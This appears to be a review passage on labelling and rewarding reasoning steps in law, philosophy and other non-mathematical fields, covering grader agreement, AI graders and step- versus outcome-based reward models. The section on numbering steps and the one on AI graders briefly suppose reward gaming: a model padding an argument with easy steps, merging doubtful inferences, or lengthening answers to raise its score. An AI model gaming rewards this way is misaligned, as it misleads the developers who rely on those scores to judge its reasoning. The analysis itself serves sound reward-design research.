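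In *Computational Argument as a Diagnostic Tool*, Lynch, Ashley and colleagues extended the study to two more Supreme Court cases, with 71 diagrams each. The correlation between the graders' first rankings was between 0.70 and 0.73 in all three cases, so the overall agreement was not peculiar to *Asahi*. The graders still disagreed widely on some diagrams, one of which received 1 out of 12 from one grader and 9 out of 12 from the other. The researchers did not yet know whether such gaps came from the grading criteria, the diagramming method or the legal argument itself.

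Lynch and colleagues did not report the middling diagrams separately, so the 0.10 has not been replicated. Their early results suggested that graders agreed on some detailed criteria but not others. This may matter more for step-level supervision than the overall correlation does, because graders can give a diagram similar total scores while disagreeing about its parts.

### Asking the model to number its steps

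A model can number its steps as it writes, so nobody has to find them afterwards. Rapanta and Walton (2016) did something similar in *The Use of Argument Maps as an Assessment Tool in Higher Education*. In their study, 205 university students filled in a map with seven fixed boxes for a claim, a main reason, two supporting reasons, an objection, a reason for the objection and a reply, so the assessors did not have to decide where each part began.

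Cacean accepts that writers can make their structure fully explicit by announcing each reason, saying which claim an objection targets, and pointing out that an illustration is not meant as a reason. People seldom write this way because it is tedious, but a model can do it on request. This largely settles how to divide the model's own answers into steps. If the model also lists the earlier steps that each step relies on, analysts can see which links it intended.

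Numbering the segments of an argument would not be enough to make analysts agree on its structure, since the students in Peldszus and Stede's experiment worked with numbered segments and still disagreed about the links. The experts' agreement of 0.83 on short, clear texts suggests that agreement could be high if the author declared every link, but none of these studies tested such texts.

Even if a model writes "step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2", graders may assume different unstated premises and give the inference different scores. Asking the model to state its premises helps, but graders may still disagree about whether the list is complete.

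Numbering also lets the model control the size of each step. Suppose an argument contains two doubtful inferences that each deserve a score of 0.6. On separate lines, their scores multiply to 0.36, but a grader who notices only one of the doubts may give 0.6 to a single line that contains both. If the argument's score is an average instead of a product, the model can raise it by adding easy steps. Adding nine safe steps at 0.95 to one weak step at 0.5 raises the average to about 0.9. A fixed template would limit both effects, but it would also distort some arguments. The seven-box map, for example, has no place for a second independent reason.

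Finally, numbering does not help with existing court opinions and policy memos, which a developer might want to use as training examples. If a model rewrites a judge's opinion as numbered steps, it has to choose one way to map the argument, and graders who see only the rewritten version can't tell what the alternatives were.

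## How far people agree on the quality of an argument

Numbering the steps and declaring the premises settles what has to be scored, but graders may still disagree about the score. The largest studies of such disagreement asked people to grade short arguments from the internet, not single steps, so they are only a rough guide to how hard it would be to label steps outside mathematics.

### Three ways for an argument to be good

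In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) combined earlier theories into one taxonomy. It separates an argument's logic (cogency), its power to persuade (effectiveness) and its contribution to settling a dispute (reasonableness).

| Main dimension | Narrower dimension | An argument does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | its premises are worth believing |
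| | Local relevance | its premises bear on the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | its premises together give enough support for the conclusion |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | it makes the author worthy of belief |
| | Emotional appeal | it makes the audience more open to the author's case |
| | Clarity | its language is correct, unambiguous and no more complex than necessary |
| | Appropriateness | its language suits the issue |
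| | Arrangement | it presents the issue, the reasons and the conclusion in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | the audience accepts the use of these arguments and the way the author states them |
| | Global relevance | it helps to resolve the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | it answers the objections that one could anticipate |

The three local dimensions under cogency come closest to a label for a single step. For the step "an ambulance is a vehicle, so the rule bars it", a grader would ask whether an ambulance is a vehicle, whether that is relevant to the rule, and whether it is enough to keep the ambulance out. The last question is the hardest to answer because rules can have exceptions.

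Graders can disagree on these dimensions without misreading the argument. One of the paper's examples is an argument that executing murderers violates their right to life. The reasoning is clear and the conclusion seems to follow, but some readers will reject the premise that murderers keep this right.

### What three experts agreed on

Wachsmuth and colleagues tried the taxonomy on 320 posts from debate websites, covering 16 issues such as a ban on plastic water bottles. In a pilot study on 20 other texts, agreement among seven of the authors was no higher than an alpha of 0.22 on any dimension. They rewrote the guidelines, and three of them then scored every post from 1 to 3 on all the dimensions and on overall quality. All three considered 304 of the posts to be arguments.

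Their published alphas run from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, but each covers only the two experts who agreed most on that dimension. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) gives the alphas for all three experts together, which are lower on every dimension.

| Dimension | Alpha, best pair | Alpha, all three | Posts on which all three gave the same score |
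|---|---|---|---|
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 27.0% |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.41 | 32.6% |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 37.2% |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 42.8% |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | 44.7% |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | 44.1% |

Agreement is low on the dimensions nearest to a step label. Wachsmuth and colleagues report that at least two of the three experts gave the same score 87.5% to 98% of the time, depending on the dimension, but three people choosing at random from three scores would do so 78% of the time.

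The experts also did not separate logic from persuasion very clearly, as their scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. Perhaps sound arguments do persuade people, or perhaps experts who meant to grade the logic were partly grading how convincing a post felt. The difference would matter in reinforcement learning, because a model would learn to produce whatever the graders actually rewarded.

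The study also provides little evidence of how well experts agree on careful reasoning, because only 13 of the 304 debate posts got a majority score of 3 for local sufficiency.

### When a low alpha exaggerates the disagreement

Emotional appeal and global sufficiency have the lowest alphas in the table, yet all three experts gave identical scores on them more often than on local acceptability. This is because most posts got the same score within each dimension. Of the 304 posts, 235 had a majority score of 2 for emotional appeal, and 231 had a majority score of 1 for global sufficiency. Much of the agreement could therefore be due to chance.

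*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Two people graded, from 0 to 10, the evidence and justifications that three AI models had produced for German fact-checks. The researchers averaged each person's scores across the three models before comparing them. Mean alpha was only 0.157, but 73% of the paired scores were within one point. For the coherence of the justifications, alpha was slightly below zero, although 92% of the pairs were within a point.

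Small grading errors can produce a low alpha when the items hardly differ in quality, as with the law students' middling diagrams. If each grader is typically off by about half a point (an error variance of 0.25) and true quality has a variance of only 0.05, alpha is about 0.17.

Hüsünbeyi and colleagues also report Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to bunched scores. It averaged 0.764, and they conclude that the graders had no large substantive disagreement. This is reassuring if the aim is to check that every output clears a pass mark of, say, 6, but less so for best-of-N selection, where alpha is the better guide because a half-point error can change the choice.

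Bunching explains less of the disagreement about local acceptability and local sufficiency, where the 2017 experts' scores were more spread out.

### Simpler questions and better-trained graders

Fifteen separate scores may be too many. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, worked with four linguists to simplify the task. Graders gave four scores, one for each main dimension and one for overall quality, and the narrower dimensions became questions to keep in mind. The resulting GAQCorpus contains 5,285 arguments from debate forums, question-and-answer forums and restaurant reviews.

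The linguists' agreement was still low on the simplified task. In pilot studies on the three kinds of text, their alphas for cogency were 0.22 for debates, 0.16 for answers and 0.41 for reviews. Their alphas for overall quality were between 0.29 and 0.34.

*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) simplified the task much further. Crowd workers judged 30,497 arguments by whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument unchanged in a speech. This question is easy, but it can still leave each worker to decide what makes an argument good. Ng and colleagues report that the average kappa was 0.12, which the 2019 paper attributed to the subjectivity of the task.

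Agreement was much higher in a study of German schoolchildren's essays. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure*, Stahl, Michel and colleagues (2024) had two experts independently score 120 essays from 1 to 4, with half points allowed. Alpha was 0.77 for relevance, 0.84 for structure, 0.92 for style, and 0.95 for both content and overall quality.

This study differed in several ways. The graders were specialists in language education from one laboratory, who practiced on 30 texts and discussed their differences before the test. Three people started by marking the structure of the same essays, and only the two most reliable went on to score quality. The essays answered only three set tasks, such as saying who was to blame for a bicycle accident, so the graders could learn what a good answer to each looked like. They judged whether an essay fitted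 its task and whether the writer had chosen useful content, not whether the premises were true or supported the conclusion well enough.

The writers were fifth-graders and ninth-graders, so the essays probably varied more in quality than debate posts do. This can't be the whole explanation, because with errors of the same size, the variance in true quality would have to be about 24 times as large to raise alpha from 0.44 to 0.95. Training, selection and familiar tasks probably reduced the errors as well, but nobody has tested them separately.

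A developer could copy most of this for legal or policy reasoning by training a few specialists on a narrow set of questions. But graders who learn a standard together may share its mistakes. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that marking the structure first may have predisposed their graders to see the essays in a certain way. Selecting graders because they agree also makes agreement look higher than it would be among equally qualified people outside the group. Asking graders narrower questions, such as whether an answer meets one item of a moral rubric, might also increase agreement.

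### The cost of averaging

The usual remedy for unreliable graders is to average several of them. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of one grader, meaning the correlation to expect between two graders' scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ graders:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The formula follows from the variances. A reliability of 0.4 means that a grader's error variance is 1.5 times the variance in true quality. Averaging three graders with independent errors divides the error variance by three, to 0.5, so the reliability of their average is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. With six graders, the error variance falls to 0.25 and the reliability rises to 0.80.

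The 2017 experts had an alpha of 0.40 across all dimensions combined. If we treat alpha or kappa as the reliability of a single grader, the grading needed to reach 0.80 on a 20-step argument is as follows.

| Reliability of one grader | Where the figure comes from | Mean of three graders | Graders needed for 0.80 | Judgments for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2017 experts, all dimensions | 0.67 | 6 | 120 |
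| 0.27 | 2017 experts, local sufficiency | 0.53 | 11 | 220 |
| 0.12 | Crowd workers recommending speeches | 0.29 | 30 | 600 |

At six judgments per step, a dataset with as many labeled steps as PRM800K would need 4.8 million judgments. Training may need fewer, because a reward model that sees many similar steps can average out random errors in their labels. But checking whether the reward model scores a particular step correctly requires a reliable label for that step.

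### Disagreement that averaging cannot remove

The formula assumes that graders measure the same thing with independent errors. Suppose instead that 60% of lawyers think a judge may read an emergency exception into the park by-law and 40% think not. The average grade from 100 lawyers will be close to 0.60 every time, so it is highly reliable, but it measures how popular the two views are among lawyers rather than whether the step is sound.

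In GAQCorpus, crowd workers and linguists seem to have had different ideas of a good debate argument. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, compared the average score from ten crowd workers with the average from one to three linguists. If the disagreement were mostly noise, these averages should agree better than individual linguists do. They did for question-and-answer posts, where alpha for overall quality was 0.53, compared with 0.29 between linguists in the pilot. For debate posts, alpha was 0.19, compared with 0.33 in the pilot. The pilots used fewer texts, which makes these comparisons less certain.

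Graders sometimes interpret the same text as different arguments. One debate post in the linguists' pilot defends censorship on the grounds that free speech might allow people to challenge "Our Leader", and it may be ironic. Three linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5, and the average of 2.7 describes the post poorly whether or not it is ironic.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recorded why experts disagreed. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers to a proposal. When they worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their scores in pairs, and an AI model sorted 129 of the disagreements by main cause:

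- In 23%, someone had misread the proposal or both researchers found it confusing.
- In 9%, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work.
- In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize.
- In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

The remaining disagreements were about how well a proposal answered its prompt, or had other causes. Averaging ratings would reduce the effect of careless misreadings, but it can't settle which expectations or priorities are right.

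In this study, averaging did not increase agreement. Before discussion, researchers' strongly confident judgments agreed with those of other researchers 59% of the time, and averaging them with a discussion partner's scores gave 57%. After discussion, strongly confident judgments agreed 68% of the time. Across all judgments, however, agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after. Discussion may have done more to teach the researchers which of their opinions to trust than to improve those opinions, though there were fewer than 80 strongly confident comparisons at either stage.

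### Labels that record disagreement

An opposing view, sometimes called perspectivism, is that a label should record the spread of opinion rather than the average. If three graders give one step scores of 3, 3 and 3 and another step scores of 1, 3 and 5, both steps average 3, even though the first is mediocre and the second is controversial. A model would benefit from training labels that preserve this difference.

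The step loss used in mathematics can also handle fractional labels. If four of six graders call a step sound, its label can be 0.67 instead of 1, much like the soft labels in *Math-Shepherd*. If graders rated steps on a scale instead, the model would need to predict a probability for each score. A developer could also train a separate scorer for each grader or school of thought, which would show whether a legal argument appeals only to readers who favor literal interpretation.

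Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, give some support to this view. They trained simple programs to predict each 2017 expert's scores from features of the text, such as word choice and length. The programs clearly succeeded with one expert but barely with another. Wachsmuth and Werner do not know whether the predictable expert was more reliable or more easily influenced by surface features, and they question whether the average of the three experts' scores is the right target.

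Recording the spread has two difficulties. It preserves mistakes along with genuine differences of opinion, so a grader who misread the step counts as another perspective. Small panels also measure the spread badly. If graders in general are split evenly on a step, a panel of six will still divide 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time, which makes a controversial step look nearly settled.

Reinforcement learning also needs a single reward, so someone has to decide how much a controversial step is worth. Keeping the spread of expert ratings at least makes that decision explicit, whereas averaging them automatically treats a step that divides experts as equal to one they all find mediocre.

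### Consistent AI graders

AI graders are cheap enough to score every step many times, and their scores can be very consistent. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now several generations old, score the 2017 posts at least three times each. Alpha between repeated runs ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 0.40 for the three experts and 0.37 for student volunteers.

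Consistency of this kind shows only that a model repeats its judgements, which may still be wrong. GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts about local and global sufficiency, even on posts where the experts had been unanimous, so running it more often would only have repeated the disagreement.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also found that adding five PaLM 2 ratings to the three experts' ratings raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50, and they recommend using models as additional graders. But the first PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37, and alpha passed 0.40 only with the third, as the runs began to agree with one another. These figures are roughly what we would expect if PaLM 2 agreed with the experts at 0.34 and with itself at 0.76. The experts were no more reliable than before, and the rise mostly reflects repeated ratings from the same model. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge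 that nobody has shown that repeated runs behave like different people.

Agreement with people is a better test of an AI grader, but it is not conclusive either. In Wachsmuth and Werner's experiment, a program that used only measures of length predicted the experts' average score for overall quality with a typical error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.45 for always guessing the mean. Such a program always gives the same argument the same score and partly agrees with experts, but a model trained to maximize its scores would learn to write longer arguments.

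### Can current models match experts?

Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to test newer models. Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, explains that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth on such tasks, so the team looked for cases where people agree. They kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time.

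The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 tests, so this is barely above chance. None of the other 18 models did better than chance could explain, and the lowest score was about 41%.

A model could be consistent without sharing the experts' judgment. Among the failing models, Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 changed their stated probabilities by an average of seven percentage points or less when the researchers repeated a question or swapped the order of the proposals. Still, across all the models, those less sensitive to order tended to be more accurate, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign.

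One result is more encouraging for grading in parts. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but almost no correlation with the models' own overall choices. The models could recognize something the researchers valued, but it had little effect on their overall choices. A grader that combined separate scores might do better than one that gives a single verdict, although Baig and colleagues did not test this.

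The comparison may also understate what both the researchers and Fable 5 can do. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the team filtered the pairs, so the 77% does not measure expert ability in general. Researchers were strongly confident in fewer than one in five of the comparisons they made after discussion. A training set built the same way would leave out most close calls, where a model most needs guidance. Even a model that reached 77% would only match researchers' preferences, because *TASTE* does not test whether the proposals they prefer lead to better research.

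## Step scores against whole-answer scores outside mathematics

Each exam question has a keyed answer, which avoids much of the disagreement among graders. Law and philosophy have exams too, so researchers have used them to test whether step scoring works outside mathematics and whether it works better than scoring the whole answer.

### A step scorer for fourteen subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested process reward models on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small language model answered each question 16 times. Each reward model scored the steps of every solution, and the solution's lowest step score set the weight of its answer in a vote. Five reward models trained only on mathematics barely improved on an unweighted majority vote in law and philosophy.

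The team then trained its own process reward model, VersaPRM, on all 14 subjects. The small model wrote 84,098 solutions to 5,750 other questions, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, looked for the first bad step in each solution.

| Subject | Majority vote | Best of five math-trained models | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Law | 35.9% | 37.2% | 43.9% |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
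| History | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The gain over majority voting was largest in law, but the test had only 145 law questions, so the gain amounts to 11 or 12 more correct answers. In philosophy, it amounts to about six.

The step labels behind these gains were rough. The researchers checked 90 labelled solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the "sound" labels and 70% of the "flawed" ones. The labelling model's prompt had included the keyed answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When the researchers removed both, agreement on the "sound" labels fell to 7%, or about two solutions in 30. Because they removed both at once, it is unclear which mattered more. If it was the keyed answer, this labelling method would fail in a dispute that has no key.

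The definitions also suit exams better than contested arguments. They count a step as bad if it is wrong, irrelevant, a dead end or hard to verify, for instance because checking it requires an obscure reference. A lawyer's best step may rest on an obscure precedent, so it could be labeled bad.

VersaPRM's results show that training on law helps a reward model judge answers about law. Zeng and colleagues did not train an outcome reward model on the same questions, so the results don't establish that step labels were responsible.

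### Four kinds of reward model

Lee and colleagues compared step scores with whole-answer scores outside mathematics. They trained four kinds of reward model from the same base model, using the VersaPRM questions, solutions and step labels.

| | Gives a score directly | Writes a review first |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns from final answers** | Outcome classifier | Outcome reviewer |
| **Learns from step labels** | Step classifier | Step reviewer |

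The two classifiers are an ordinary outcome reward model and process reward model. The process reward model uses a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. The two reviewers are language models that write a critique ending with "Yes" or "No". The outcome reviewer judges only the answer, while the step reviewer marks each step correct or incorrect and stops at the first error. For each solution, the researchers sampled ten reviews and averaged the probability of "Yes".

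The outcome reviewer is prompted to verify the solution step by step, so it can examine every inference even though it wasn't trained on step labels.

In mathematics, where people had labeled the steps, the step classifier beat the outcome classifier, as earlier work had found. Both reviewers did better than both classifiers, but the outcome reviewer was slightly better than the step reviewer at choosing answers, so even in mathematics step labels had an advantage only among the classifiers.

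That advantage disappeared across the 14 subjects. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy, averaged over all subjects, for solutions written by five models.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Outcome classifier | Step classifier | Outcome reviewer | Step reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
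| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The two classifiers always scored within a point of each other. The outcome reviewer beat the next best method by two to five points, and Lee and colleagues report that it improved results in every subject, including law and philosophy. They describe the step reviewer as uncompetitive, which slightly understates its performance, since it beat both classifiers on solutions by Gemma and the larger Llama.

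The researchers also tested the same reward models on medical exam questions (MedQA) and law exam questions (LEXam). Both reviewers clearly beat both classifiers. The outcome reviewer beat the step reviewer on solutions by SmolLM3 and about equaled it on solutions by Gemma. On these exams, writing a review mattered more than the choice between step and outcome labels. However, the evidence is thin because the researchers left out the other three models, which had done worse than random guessing.

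The outcome reviewer took more than 100 times as long per solution as either classifier, but the reviewers lost little accuracy when trained on a single subject, while the classifiers lost a lot. The reviewers' smaller loss is useful in a field such as law, where labelled examples are scarce.

### Why long solutions are harder to score by step

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness of step scoring outside mathematics. The first is that errors build up over a long solution. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the logarithm of the product of the step scores and the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is right. For a solution with $T$ steps, they prove that

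$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \geq (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the minimum average variance of the error on one step, $k$ is the greatest distance in steps at which two errors can still be related, and $\rho$ limits how far related errors can cancel out. The theorem assumes that $\sigma^2$ is larger than $2k\rho$, so the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

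Multiplying step scores adds their logarithms, so each step adds its own error to the logarithm of the solution's score. If the errors are independent and each is typically 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the total error is typically 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25. Overestimates of those sizes would inflate the solution's score by factors of 1.22 and 1.65.

A companion theorem puts a fixed limit on an outcome model's error for solutions of any length, but it assumes that the variance of that error does not grow with length. The contrast between the theorems depends heavily on this assumption, which may not hold because a long argument may well be harder to judge as a whole too.

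The first theorem also concerns the product of step scores, while the main experiments used the minimum. The minimum has a similar weakness. If a step scorer wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one step in 19% of sound four-step solutions and 72% of sound 25-step solutions.

The experiments give the idea some support. As solutions got longer, both step models became worse, relative to the outcome models, at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also correlated, across subjects, the average number of steps in a solution with each reward model's improvement over a majority vote.

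| Reward model | Correlation between length and improvement |
|---|---|
| Step classifier | −0.058 |
| Step reviewer | −0.608 |
| Outcome classifier | 0.316 |
| Outcome reviewer | 0.399 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53, positive or negative, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the step reviewer's correlation is that strong. The step classifier's is practically zero.

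### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Longer solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake and correct it, which the first-error convention cannot represent. Lee and colleagues measured this effect on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark with human-labelled steps. In 15.3% of cases, the solution contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Step models were especially bad at recognizing that these answers were right. A larger base model helped the outcome models but made the step models worse, possibly because a larger model learns the convention more thoroughly.

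The outcome models could have memorized which answers went with which questions. To test this, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the final step unchanged. The outcome models' scores dropped sharply, so they had been using the reasoning.

This test is somewhat unfair to step scoring. When a right answer follows a wrong step, the reasoning may have recovered, or it may have reached the answer by luck. A step model that rejects lucky answers is doing what its developers wanted, but the test counts the rejection as an error. Gan and colleagues criticize conventional process reward models for classifying each step without modelling how it depends on the one before. Their approach includes a repair probability, which lets a later step restore sound reasoning. It could in principle separate recoveries from lucky errors, but they tested it on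 mathematics.

### Noisy labels

The second explanation is that AI-written step labels are often wrong. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by randomly flipping some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The step classifier's accuracy was highly sensitive to the flips, while the step reviewer was robust to them. Random flips may understate the problem, because an AI labeller's mistakes probably follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

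Replacing about 60% of the multi-subject step labels with labels from a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the step classifier's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B solutions from 65.6% to 66.6%. That put it about one percentage point ahead of the outcome classifier but more than three points behind the outcome reviewer. Label quality therefore seems to explain some of the weakness of step scoring, but not most of the outcome reviewer's lead.

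Noise affected the step reviewer differently, through the selection of its training examples. A larger model wrote the training reviews for both reviewers, and the researchers kept only those that matched the labels. A review for the outcome reviewer had to match the answer key, while one for the step reviewer had to match every step label up to the first error. Long solutions offer more chances for a mismatch, so the filter removed many of them.

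| | Reviews kept, outcome reviewer | Reviews kept, step reviewer | Length shift, outcome reviewer | Length shift, step reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 51.6% | 22.7% | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Philosophy | 48.6% | 26.8% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Engineering | 37.0% | 13.5% | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| All subjects | 51.1% | 28.0% | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The length shift is the average number of steps by which solution lengths in the training set would have to change to match those in the test set. The step reviewer tended to do worse in subjects with a larger shift (a correlation of −0.625). Law and philosophy had fairly small shifts, so the shift should have hurt the step reviewer less there than in engineering. In law, however, the researchers kept fewer than a quarter of the reviews. They discarded reviews for being too long or badly formatted as well as for disagreeing with the labels.

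If the filter caused the poor results, relaxing it should have improved accuracy. A looser rule kept 45.5% of the reviews instead of 28.0% and cut the overall length shift from 3.1 to 2.0, but accuracy rose by only about half a point. The length shift and the poor results occur together, but the researchers have not shown that one causes the other.

### What a law exam leaves out

All these comparisons use questions with answer keys, so they test knowledge of law and philosophy more than skill in contested argument. In one law question from the training data, a shopper sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. The solution concludes that the shopper had no duty to act, which matches the key. A model-written review notes that some jurisdictions might impose a duty when helping is safe, but follows the traditional common-law rule. The answer is graded against the key,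 even though whether to recognize such a duty might be the whole dispute in court.

Another training example concerns whether a neighbor may testify that a plaintiff always crosses the street outside the crosswalk. The review includes a doubt about whether "frequently" is regular enough to count as a habit, which some jurisdictions might not accept, but it marks the step correct. A right-or-wrong label omits this doubt, which is useful information when a step is defeasible.

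The most successful method also used the answer key to choose which reviews the outcome reviewer learned from. Without a key, a developer would need experts to judge whole answers and would have to deal with disagreements over how to grade arguments. Lee and colleagues recommend outcome reviewers for law and medicine when reliability comes first. Their evidence supports this for exam questions, but they warn against using these models for real legal or medical decisions. Zeng and colleagues leave harder, open-ended problems to future work.

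### Step rewards that depend on the final answer

Other researchers have looked for ways to reward the reasoning without relying on a right-or-wrong label for every step. Most of these designs still use an answer key.

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer key to construct a reference solution. It gives the model a question with its keyed answer, has the model write several solutions, and keeps the one that makes that answer most probable. The model later attempts the question without help, and the method cuts each attempt into pieces of equal length. The reward for a piece depends on how much the attempt so far raises the probability that the model would go on to write some remaining part of the reference. The reward for the last piece instead increases with how probable that piece makes the keyed answer. Later pieces count for more, so a false start matters less.

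This reward applies only when every attempt at a question fails; otherwise, training uses the ordinary outcome reward. On a reading-comprehension test, a small model scored 70.7% when trained with step rewards and 68.4% when trained the same way without them. On open-ended medical questions, the scores were 24.3% and 22.4%, respectively.

The results depended heavily on the details of the design. The reading score was 68.0% when all pieces had equal weight, slightly lower than with no step reward, and 66.2% when the reference was picked at random from the candidates. The method could also score an argument unfairly if it reaches the right verdict on different grounds, since it rewards reasoning that leads towards one particular solution.

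Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained models that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. A judge model reads each turn of reasoning and searching, picks the relevant items from a list of principles such as correctness and relevance, and awards points. The step score $s$ is the share of available points that the turn earns. The final answer's score $o$ is 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not, and the step reward is

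$$r = s + o - 1$$

A turn that scores 0.8 earns a reward of 0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. No turn in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward, which discourages a model from collecting points for steps that only look good. However, even a perfect turn earns nothing if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 40.0% over seven question sets, compared with 38.1% for the best method that used only final answers. In further tests with a smaller model on three of the sets, the full method averaged 49%, but this fell to 36% without the principles and 38% without the adjustment for the final answer. Search-R1, which used only final answers, averaged 43% on the same sets, so in these tests the step reward helped only when the method included both parts.

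The trained judge was right about 61.3% of steps on a benchmark the team built, only slightly better than its 59.0% before training. Yet replacing it with the untrained judge lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 40.0% to 34.9%. One likely reason is that untrained judges often failed to return a usable score, so part of the benefit may have come from better formatting rather than better judgment.

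*FaithMed* (2026), on medical reasoning, also varies the criteria from step to step. A step that searches for evidence must meet criteria for acquiring it, and a step that follows a successful search must meet criteria for appraising and applying the results. The method then compares each step with others that the model took when it had similar evidence. This resembles a licensed label, which is assigned to a step based on the record so far.

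These designs link step rewards to outcomes in nearly opposite ways. Zhong and colleagues use step rewards only when every attempt fails. Posterior GRPO, a method for writing code from Yang and colleagues, rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct. Xu and colleagues always use step rewards but lower them after a wrong answer. Nobody has compared the three on the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists difficult calibration and conflicting signals as the main weaknesses of combining step and outcome rewards.

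There are ways other than step rewards to help a model that keeps failing. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained models on chains of linear equations or logical implications, and in half of them altered one link so that the conclusion no longer followed. GRPO with rewards for final answers alone performed poorly on these tasks, and training could collapse when failures dominated early on. Adding a known correct solution to every group of attempts made training stable, because the model always had a success to learn from. The researchers could supply these solutions because they had generated the problems themselves, but a contested legal question has no known correct solution to add.

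### Scoring qualities of the whole reasoning

One design needs neither an answer key for its reward nor any division into steps. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, score a model's reasoning as a whole on three dimensions:

- **Confidence:** how probable the model found its own words as it wrote them.
- **Relevance:** how well the reasoning fits the question, any documents supplied with it, and the final answer.
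- **Coherence:** a score for consistency and overall quality from a separate outcome reward model.

One argument against step scoring is that it can miss an error in how steps connect when each step looks fine by itself. This resembles the holist's worry that a reason's force depends on its context.

To test the scores as a training signal, the researchers took 20 answers to each question and trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. For comparison, they trained the same model to prefer a random right answer to a random wrong one. The dimension scores gave better results on all 19 benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the test used for VersaPRM, accuracy was 48.7% with the dimension scores and 46.4% with the right and wrong answers. The comparison somewhat favors the dimension scores, because the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from each set of 20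 but picked the right and wrong answers at random.

In reinforcement learning, rewards for right answers and dimension scores worked best together. Llama-3.1-8B reached 42.3% on MMLU-Pro with only rewards for right answers, 43.2% with only dimension scores and 47.8% with both.

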